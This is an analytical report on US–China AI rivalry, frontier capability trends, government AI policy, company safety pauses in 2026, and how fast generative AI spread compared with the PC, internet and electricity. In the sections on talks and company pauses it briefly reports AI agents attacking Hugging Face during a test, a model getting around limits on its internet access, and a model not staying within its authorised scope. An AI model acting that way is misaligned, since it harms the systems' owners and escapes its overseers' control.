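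The evidence is suggestive, but Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Chinese developers had other reasons to be active in these years. The country's AI industry was growing quickly, and its government was already promoting open-source software before the chip controls. Publishing a model's weights is a common strategy for a company that is behind, because it attracts users who would otherwise choose the leader. It also lets foreign customers run a Chinese model on their own machines without sending data to China. Meta had similar commercial reasons for releasing Llama.

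The controls probably boosted China's chip industry more than its use of open weights. Huawei and other Chinese chip makers gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and Beijing considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought domestic chips. Huawei's chips were still behind Nvidia's at the end of 2025. So far, China's chip industry has mostly recreated hardware and software that already existed elsewhere.

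### What R1 changed in American laboratories

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests, was free to download, and cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1 to access through DeepSeek. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call. If a foreign rival can speed up American laboratories, the effect should be visible in the months after this shock.

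Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive for its price and the competition "invigorating", and promised to "pull up some releases". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old, at a cost in line with the existing trend, and that this made export controls more important. Anthropic was already lobbying for stricter controls. The table compares what companies did in 2025 with what they had planned.

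| Date | What the company did | Plans before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announced Stargate, up to $500 billion of data centres over four years | Under discussion since 2024 |
| 24 January | Meta set its capital spending for the year at $60–65 billion | Told investors in October 2024 to expect significant growth |
| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model for free users | Announced on 20 December for about the end of January |
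| 6 February | OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning | None known; Altman credited R1 |
| 16 April | OpenAI released o3 | Demonstrated on 20 December |
| 5 August | OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019 | None known |

R1 seems to have changed how openly OpenAI released its models more than how fast it developed them. On 31 January, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in March he announced plans to release one. When it came out as gpt-oss, it was well behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, so it did not advance the frontier.

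Altman didn't say which releases he had brought forward. The most prominent release, o3-mini, came out when OpenAI had said it would. In February he said OpenAI would not release o3 separately, then changed his mind in April. Some smaller products may have come out a few weeks early. But releasing a model a month early would raise the index by only about one point for that month, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score.

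OpenAI also priced o3-mini 63% below the model it replaced. R1 may have contributed to the lower price, since it was cheaper still, but prices were already falling quickly. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures cited by Jin and colleagues.

Investment rose after R1, contrary to what investors had expected. In early February 2025, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion. Both ended up spending much more. Their executives attributed the increases mostly to demand for cloud computing, which exceeded what the companies could supply. They also argued that people would use more AI as it became cheaper. R1 may have strengthened their resolve to invest, but the spending can be explained without it.

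### When the frontier sped up

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Progress on a separate measure from METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete on its own, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Growth has since been fairly steady. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 rises by 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, compared with about 165 on that line. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year.

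The acceleration began in April 2024, nine months before R1, so R1 can't have caused it. China's lag was then near its longest, since no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, which was 13 months old. Models of patent races predict that a leader works hardest when its rival is close, so by that logic China should have had little influence at the time. American companies may have expected China to catch up, but their more immediate competitors were each other. Between February and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI took the top place from one another several times.

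It is harder to tell whether R1 had a smaller, delayed effect. Only two of the record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, came out before R1, too few to show how fast the frontier would have risen without it. A response that depended on new data centres would also have taken a year or more to appear. The frontier rose about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The faster rise could be a delayed response to China, but errors in the scores could produce a difference that large.

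The index's scale is another limitation. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI, compares the index to IQ and notes that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. Ten points at the top may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points lower down, so a steady trend could hide a real speedup or slowdown. Even a truly steady pace could depend on rivalry if progress gets harder and companies have to keep increasing their effort to maintain it.

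### Other explanations for the speedup

The best explanation for the 2024 speedup is a change in how companies train models. Before 2024, most progress came from larger models and more text. Companies then began using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens the ones that work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of this method and of reasoning models. The September 2026 data fit this explanation well, because models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year up to early 2025, less than half the rate of reasoning models. However, the two groups cover different periods, and companies may have moved their best people to reasoning models.

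Capital is another possible explanation, because more money buys more chips for training and for the experiments that lead to new methods. But AI investment was rising quickly both before and after April 2024, so it explains the continued progress better than the sudden acceleration.

AI-assisted research may now be producing a second acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that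 faster growth in training computing was not the reason. Researchers used the models mainly as assistants.

Epoch AI's index doesn't show a doubling like this, partly because it covers many companies and partly because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's finding also has weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

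If METR is right, progress at the frontier could keep accelerating even if US–China relations improved. Rivalry could still affect how readily companies hand over research to AI before they can supervise it well, but competition with other domestic companies would give them most of the same incentive to do so.

### Private and public money

In the simple contest model, an additional rival matters mainly if the government responds by increasing the prize or lowering costs. So far, direct public spending on AI in the US has been small compared with private spending. The figures below cover different periods and purposes, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. The Financial Times compiled the private totals, which include some spending unrelated to AI, and the estimate for China's government comes from Bank of America analysts.

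| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $410 billion | 2025 |
| Capital spending planned by the same companies | About $725 billion | 2026 |
| US grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act | $39 billion | Several years from 2022 |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Chinese government spending on AI infrastructure | About $56 billion | 2025 |
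| China's third national chip fund | About $47 billion | Several years from 2024 |

The four American companies plan to increase their spending by about $315 billion in 2026 alone, more than all the public sums in the table combined. Their 2025 spending was also well above the Apollo programme's in its peak year, which was equivalent to about $244 billion today. Private investors put a further $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stanford's 2026 index, although some of that money pays for the same data centres.

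Fear of China helped pass the CHIPS Act, and a factory built with its grants could make AI chips for decades. But new chip factories take years to build, and the chips used for the frontier models of 2023 to 2025 came almost entirely from Taiwan. American public money has therefore probably made little difference to the frontier so far.

Public money matters more in China than in the US. Bank of America's analysts expected the Chinese government to spend more than twice as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 as the country's large internet companies. Some of this spending would have happened anyway, since Beijing has supported strategic industries for decades. But the chip funds are a response to dependence on foreign suppliers, and the US controls made that dependence a much bigger problem. Rivalry may have increased AI investment more in China, which is behind, than in the US.

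### The split in research

Rivalry could also slow the frontier by keeping researchers apart. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each pair of countries, they compared how often researchers wrote papers together or cited one another with how often they would if partners were random, given how much each country collaborates overall. Without this adjustment, large countries would always look close. In 2021, for example, Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues and Tunisian researchers wrote 52, but these made up 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's.

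American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time, but the total fell further below the number expected from the two countries' output. Citations followed the same pattern. The UK and Germany developed closer research ties with the US, while countries such as South Korea and Singapore did so with China. France, Japan and Canada strengthened their ties with both.

The US–China divergence began in the 2000s, long before the chip controls, so recent rivalry can't be its only cause. China built a large research community in those years, and its scientists needed foreign partners less. The data on joint papers end in 2021, so they can't show whether the divergence has widened since.

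The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues provide better evidence of cause and effect in a study of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that investigated researchers with links to China between 2018 and 2022. After it began, Chinese scientists who had previously worked with Americans published lower-quality papers on average, and the effect was stronger for the most productive of them. The study covers science in general, so the loss in AI could be larger or smaller.

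Chinese and American researchers still learn from each other's work without writing papers together. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, so laboratories everywhere could study it. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open-weight models at similar rates, and that Chinese developers also use American ones heavily. American companies share much less about their best models, though they would have commercial reasons for secrecy even without Chinese competitors.

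## Government decisions on the pace of AI, 2025–2026

Besides controlling chips, governments can change the pace of AI by granting permits, buying AI for their own staff and armed forces, and deciding how strictly to regulate developers. In 2025 and 2026, American officials justified many of these decisions by pointing to China, while Chinese officials talked more about their own economy. Leaders often cite a foreign rival to justify what they already wanted to do, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of what they would have done without one.

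### America's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 measures under the heading "Winning the Race". The officials who introduced it compared the contest over AI to the space race.

On the same day, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approval of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order lets more of these data centres skip a full environmental review and opens federal land to them. The next day, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

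These changes to federal environmental review probably saved little time in 2025 and 2026. Review applies when a project needs federal land, money or permits, and companies build most data centres on private land with private money. The companies mainly wait for grid connections, gas turbines and local approval. Reviews do delay some of the power lines and pipelines that data centres need, so the savings could grow later.

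Trump would probably have weakened environmental review even without the rivalry with China. He had promised to do so for oil, gas and mining, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed such reviews in a case about a railway for Utah oil. In January 2025 President Biden had also opened federal sites to AI data centres, and he too cited national security. Fear of China may explain why both presidents gave data centres special treatment.

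The administration also used the race to argue against state AI laws. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Under the plan, agencies could consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. About a week later, New York's governor signed a safety law for the most advanced models. California had passed a similar law in September.

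Even a complete ban on state AI laws would have done little to speed up frontier AI development. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which takes staff time but doesn't delay releases. Companies would have reason to oppose state laws even without the rivalry with China, because one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty different ones.

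The measures on federal use probably had more effect. The plan called for agencies to give the best language models to all employees whose work could benefit. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. But federal use was already growing fast. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 agencies had reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and that their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The companies also had a commercial reason to get government staff used to their products.

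In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and the Energy Department's computers for scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The next month, the department announced about $320 million for it. As a share of the economy, this was a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's cost at its peak.

### China's AI Plus initiative

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI Plus initiative a month after the American plan. The policy is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are penetration rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for AI agents and "new-generation" smart devices.

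Going from 70% to 90% in three years on a logistic curve requires a slope b of about 0.45 a year, since ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.3) is 1.35. That is slightly faster than the internet spread through American homes in 1997–2001, when b was about 0.38. However, the State Council didn't define the penetration rate. If a new phone with AI features counts as a smart device, China could get most of the way to the targets as people replace their phones, even if they hardly use AI.

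In January 2026, the industry ministry and other departments added their own targets, calling for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications in manufacturing by 2027. Officials can count these easily, but a factory can install an agent and get little out of it.

China had strong domestic reasons for AI Plus. Its working-age population is shrinking, and consumers have spent cautiously since the property market slumped. Premier Li Qiang had introduced the phrase in March 2024. It echoes Internet Plus, a similar programme that dates from 2015, well before the US restricted sales of AI chips. The State Council's document doesn't name the United States. Given its domestic problems, the government would probably have promoted AI in industry even without a foreign rival.

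Rivalry may still have affected the form of the policy. Chinese companies can't easily buy enough advanced chips to train the largest models, so spreading good models widely is a more promising way for China to gain from AI. The government's preference for Chinese chips and software is also partly a response to American controls.

Some of the adoption that Beijing wanted had begun before the initiative. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, hospitals and local governments rushed to install its models. A paper in *JAMA* that spring reported that at least 300 hospitals were using them and raised concerns about patient safety. The hospitals were responding to a free, capable model and the excitement around it, months before the State Council set any targets. Pride in a Chinese company that had caught up with the Americans may also have contributed.

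### Military adoption

Armed forces have the most direct reason to match a rival's adoption of AI. In August 2023, the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon put about $1 billion into it over two years. Press reports said the armed forces had received hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. Some weren't ready for combat, and the military struggled to find software that could control drones from different manufacturers. The Pentagon started the programme and set its deadline because of China, but it still had manufacturing and software problems.

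Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, began in 2017 as a way to pick out objects in drone footage, and much of its development took place in conflicts that didn't involve China. Its first users were fighting the Islamic State, and American forces later used it to find targets in Iraq and Syria. By 2025 it had more than 20,000 users. Researchers at Georgetown University reported that one army unit using Maven needed only about 20 people for targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure of 20 comes from exercises, so the saving in a real war could be smaller.

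The Pentagon has moved faster with chatbots. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December, it opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial models, and counted more than a million users within about two months. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, and to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. His order is an official example of the fear channel. However, the user count doesn't measure how much staff use the site, and using chatbots for tasks like drafting memos doesn't necessarily change how the military fights.

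The administration was also willing to give up a leading model over a domestic dispute. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If the administration had cared only about staying ahead of China, it would have had a reason to compromise.

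China publishes a total defence budget, about 1.8 trillion yuan ($250 billion) for 2025, but no figure for military AI. Georgetown researchers found 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2023 and 2024. The awards show broad interest, but a contract for a prototype doesn't mean a weapon is in service. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to drive itself, and the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in September. Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and Chinese military experts have written about its shortage of good data, sensors and trained staff.

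The US and Chinese militaries would probably have adopted AI even without their rivalry, if only because of what they learned from the drone war in Ukraine. But each has planned around the other, and the rivalry seems to have brought forward spending and orders, though it is less clear that it has led to earlier effective use.

### The call to slow down

Supporters of rapid development often claim that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither can risk slowing down. This claim faced some criticism in the 2026 debate.

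In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between those companies on pace, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

Amodei argued for both slower progress and tighter limits on chip sales to China. His reasoning is similar to Aschenbrenner's, that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei supported three bills to tighten export restrictions, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

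Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At a press conference on 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. He also said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

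Prominent Chinese experts also opposed slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should put development first and not restrict its AI industry unnecessarily. He wanted limits only on systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, adds that the speakers favoured cooperation with the US on safety.

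### Talks between the two governments

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI accidents and misuse. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

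Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other and find technical staff to do it. One likely reason to notify would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This is a realistic worry, since nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test that July.

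The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as the 27th. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on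 weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in November 2024 to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and American officials don't want them to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

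### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

While the governments talked, two of the leading American companies slowed some of their own work.

| 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Safety, after the attack on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Until it had better safeguards | A model got around limits on its internet access |
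| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse |

OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was transferring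 more than 100 other employees. But smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

The pauses disprove the strongest version of the claim that nobody can slow down. Both companies held back while Chinese models were only months behind, and the US government didn't make them hurry. A company may also have commercial reasons for caution, since a model that breaks into other people's computers would hurt its business. Anthropic had also gone public 11 days before it announced the delay. Its share price rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, but it had fallen the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

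The pauses are a much weaker test of whether companies could slow down for a year. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to his proposals. A six-week delay is about 12% to 23% of that lead. Aschenbrenner would himself spend six months of a two-year lead, or 25%, on safety. Someone who fully accepts the rivalry argument could therefore approve of a six-week delay.

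The effect on the frontier is probably small. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and other companies kept releasing models, including several versions of Gemini 4 from Google that autumn. If each company pauses at a different time, the best available model can keep improving at almost the usual rate.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving future models. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of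 rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability.

On that assumption, 14-day waits would total at most 12 weeks. The waits Amodei wants from Congress would total 12 to 18 months, at least as long as the entire American lead. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. China's progress might also slow if its companies depend on copying American advances. Still, a legal waiting period would be a far more severe test of the claim about rivalry than anything companies have done so far.

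Such a law became more likely after the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections. OpenAI wants common standards too, so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones. Its immediate problem is competition from other American companies, which Congress could address without China's agreement.

### Who would gain from a slower pace

A joint slowdown looks less attractive from Beijing. Chinese developers already complain that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back, so a slowdown would be a second restraint. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued its new restrictions on renting chips abroad, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the US of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The economist Cui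 Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

This complaint has some merit. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was 5.2 points behind the best American model. At 14 points a year, that gap would take about four and a half months to close. If both countries agreed to halve their pace, the gap in points would stay the same but take almost nine months to close, so an equal slowdown would leave China further behind in time.

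A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because the follower could catch up if the leader reached it first and had to wait. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI can surpass people. China would have more reason to accept a ceiling than a speed limit, and the US would have more reason to refuse one.

American officials could offer to relax chip controls in return for a joint slowdown, but Amodei wants to tighten them. His position makes sense if China would never keep a deal, because the United States could then slow down safely only if it had a large lead. But if China might keep a deal, tighter controls make one harder to reach. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes how American restrictions can push China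 towards self-reliance, and how China's progress can then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions.

Any deal on pace would also need a way for each country to check what happens inside the other's data centres. The two governments are a long way from that. They haven't explained how anyone would monitor even the Shenzhen understanding on military AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

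## How fast AI is spreading compared with the PC, the internet and electricity

The best models have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024, but people and firms may not have adopted them at the same pace. Americans have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer, and probably faster than the internet. But they still use it in only about 6% of their working hours, and economists disagree about whether it has raised productivity.

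### How many people use it

The best American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. Employed respondents answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and all respondents answer a question about use outside work. In May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI for some purpose, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The share of adults using it for any purpose was 44.6% in August 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, quarterly series).

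The economists modelled their questions on ones the Census Bureau had asked about computers since 1984, so the answers can be compared. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures each technology's spread from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. About 20% of adults used a computer three years after the IBM PC came out. The internet reached 20% of people in two years and 60% in seven. Generative AI reached about 40% in two years, or 45% by the estimate in the version published in 2026. The five-point revision is large, but much smaller than AI's lead over the PC and the internet.

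AI's early lead over computers was smaller at work. In the original estimates, 27% of workers used generative AI two years after ChatGPT, and 25% used a computer three years after the IBM PC. The gap has since widened. AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years, a share computers didn't reach until about 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC. The computer figures include people using terminals connected to older, larger machines, so they overstate how quickly the PC itself spread.

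These figures all count people who say they use the technology, however rarely. A secretary who used a word processor all day in 1984 counts the same as an accountant who asks a chatbot one question a month. But people may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. An online survey could also attract too many people who like technology, though this seems to be a small problem, because a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access, found similar ChatGPT use.

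The S-curve slope b for AI adoption among American adults has been about 0.40 a year since August 2024, compared with 0.38 for American households going online between 1997 and 2001. AI is now spreading about as fast as the internet did in its fastest years, and its lead over the internet comes mostly from the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide passed 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI. Outsiders can't check these figures, which count anyone who used the service at least once in a week. Growth slowed from about 50 million users a month between the first two dates to about 25 million a month between the last two, though some people may have moved to competing products.

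### The same race with two starting dates

Another possible starting date for AI, besides ChatGPT's release, is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The win convinced many researchers that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, was worth pursuing. The table shows how long each technology took to reach half of its potential users, measured from two kinds of starting point.

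| Technology | Reached half | Years from first mass-market service or product | Years from an earlier technical advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, US adults under 65 | Spring 2025 | 2.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) | 12.5 (AlexNet, 2012) |
| Internet, US households | 2001 | 6 (commercial traffic, 1995) | 18 (common protocol, 1983) |
| PC, US households | 2000 | 19 (IBM PC, 1981) | 29 (microprocessor, 1971) |
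| Electricity, US homes | About 1925 | 43 (Pearl Street, 1882) | 46 (light bulb, 1879) |

Whether AI has spread faster than the internet depends on the start date chosen for each. Counted from 2022, AI took less than half as long to spread as the internet did from 1995. Counted from 2012, AI took twice as long as the internet and ranks second, but that comparison is unfair because it includes AI's years of development and leaves out the internet's. If every technology is counted from an earlier advance in its development, AI ranks first again, with a smaller lead. This result changes if the internet is counted from the invention of the web in about 1990, because it then took 11 years, less time than AI.

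AI's lead over the internet therefore depends on the dates chosen, but AI spread faster than the PC and electricity under all of these choices. Only about 10% of American households had electricity three decades after the Pearl Street power station opened, according to the industry association CCIA's *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025).

If we count AI's spread from 2012, adoption should also include using products with AI built in. Companies were using deep learning for translation, speech recognition and photo search years before ChatGPT. In a Gallup survey from late 2017, 85% of American adults said they used at least one of six kinds of product with AI features, such as navigation apps and video streaming. By that definition, AI reached most American adults in about five years, although some of those products didn't depend on deep learning and few people would have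 said they were adopting AI.

### How many firms use it

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The survey covers employers of all sizes outside farming and includes a question about AI use in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used a chatbot only to write emails could reasonably say no. The Bureau now asks about use "in any of its business functions", so answers from before and after the change aren't comparable.

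A chart by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* shows rates of about 7% to 13% under the old question in September 2025, depending on firm size. Two months later, the rate under the new question was 17.3% for all firms. Joining the two series would create the appearance of a sudden boom just after the government published its AI plan. Under the new question alone, the rate rose to 19.8% by early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*) and to 24.6% by early October (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

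Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In the data published in October 2026, averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI around the end of 2025. In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms used it. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with 7% across all sectors.

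Firm size explains much of the gap between the Census figures and McKinsey's 88%, but how a survey recruits firms also matters. Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that 86% of the small businesses it surveyed used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All 2,473 respondents had taken part in the bank's small-business training programme. Owners who sign up for such training are probably more ambitious than most, and those who use AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

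Some firms may also use more AI than their managers know. Nearly half of workers use generative AI for their jobs, and many can use it through a free account without asking anyone. Different time periods also contribute to the gap between the surveys, since the Census Bureau asks firms about the last two weeks and the question for workers specifies no period.

At the pace measured with the new question, the slope b for American firms is about 0.5 a year, compared with 0.19 for electricity's share of American factory power between 1899 and 1909. But a firm counts as an AI user if one employee uses a chatbot, whereas the factory figures measure how much of the power was electric. Electrification would have looked faster if the Census Bureau had counted every factory with at least one electric motor.

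### Quick to try, slow to reorganise

Unlike electricity or the early internet, generative AI could reach most people through equipment they already had. By 2022, almost 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access, and most people had a phone that could access ChatGPT. The model runs in a data centre, so users don't need a powerful machine, and they get improvements when the company updates it. In *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*, Stackpole reports that Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote his report as a visiting fellow at Google, expects this to bring economic effects sooner than earlier technologies did.

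His argument is much stronger for first use than for economic effects. An insurance company could give every claims handler a chatbot this week. To settle claims faster, it would also have to connect the chatbot to its records, decide which claims software may approve, train staff to catch errors, and agree on who is responsible for a wrong payment. These tasks resemble the redesign of factories around electric motors, though most don't require new buildings.

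Firms seem to have done little of this reorganisation so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms using AI apply it in three or fewer business functions. Of the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use it.

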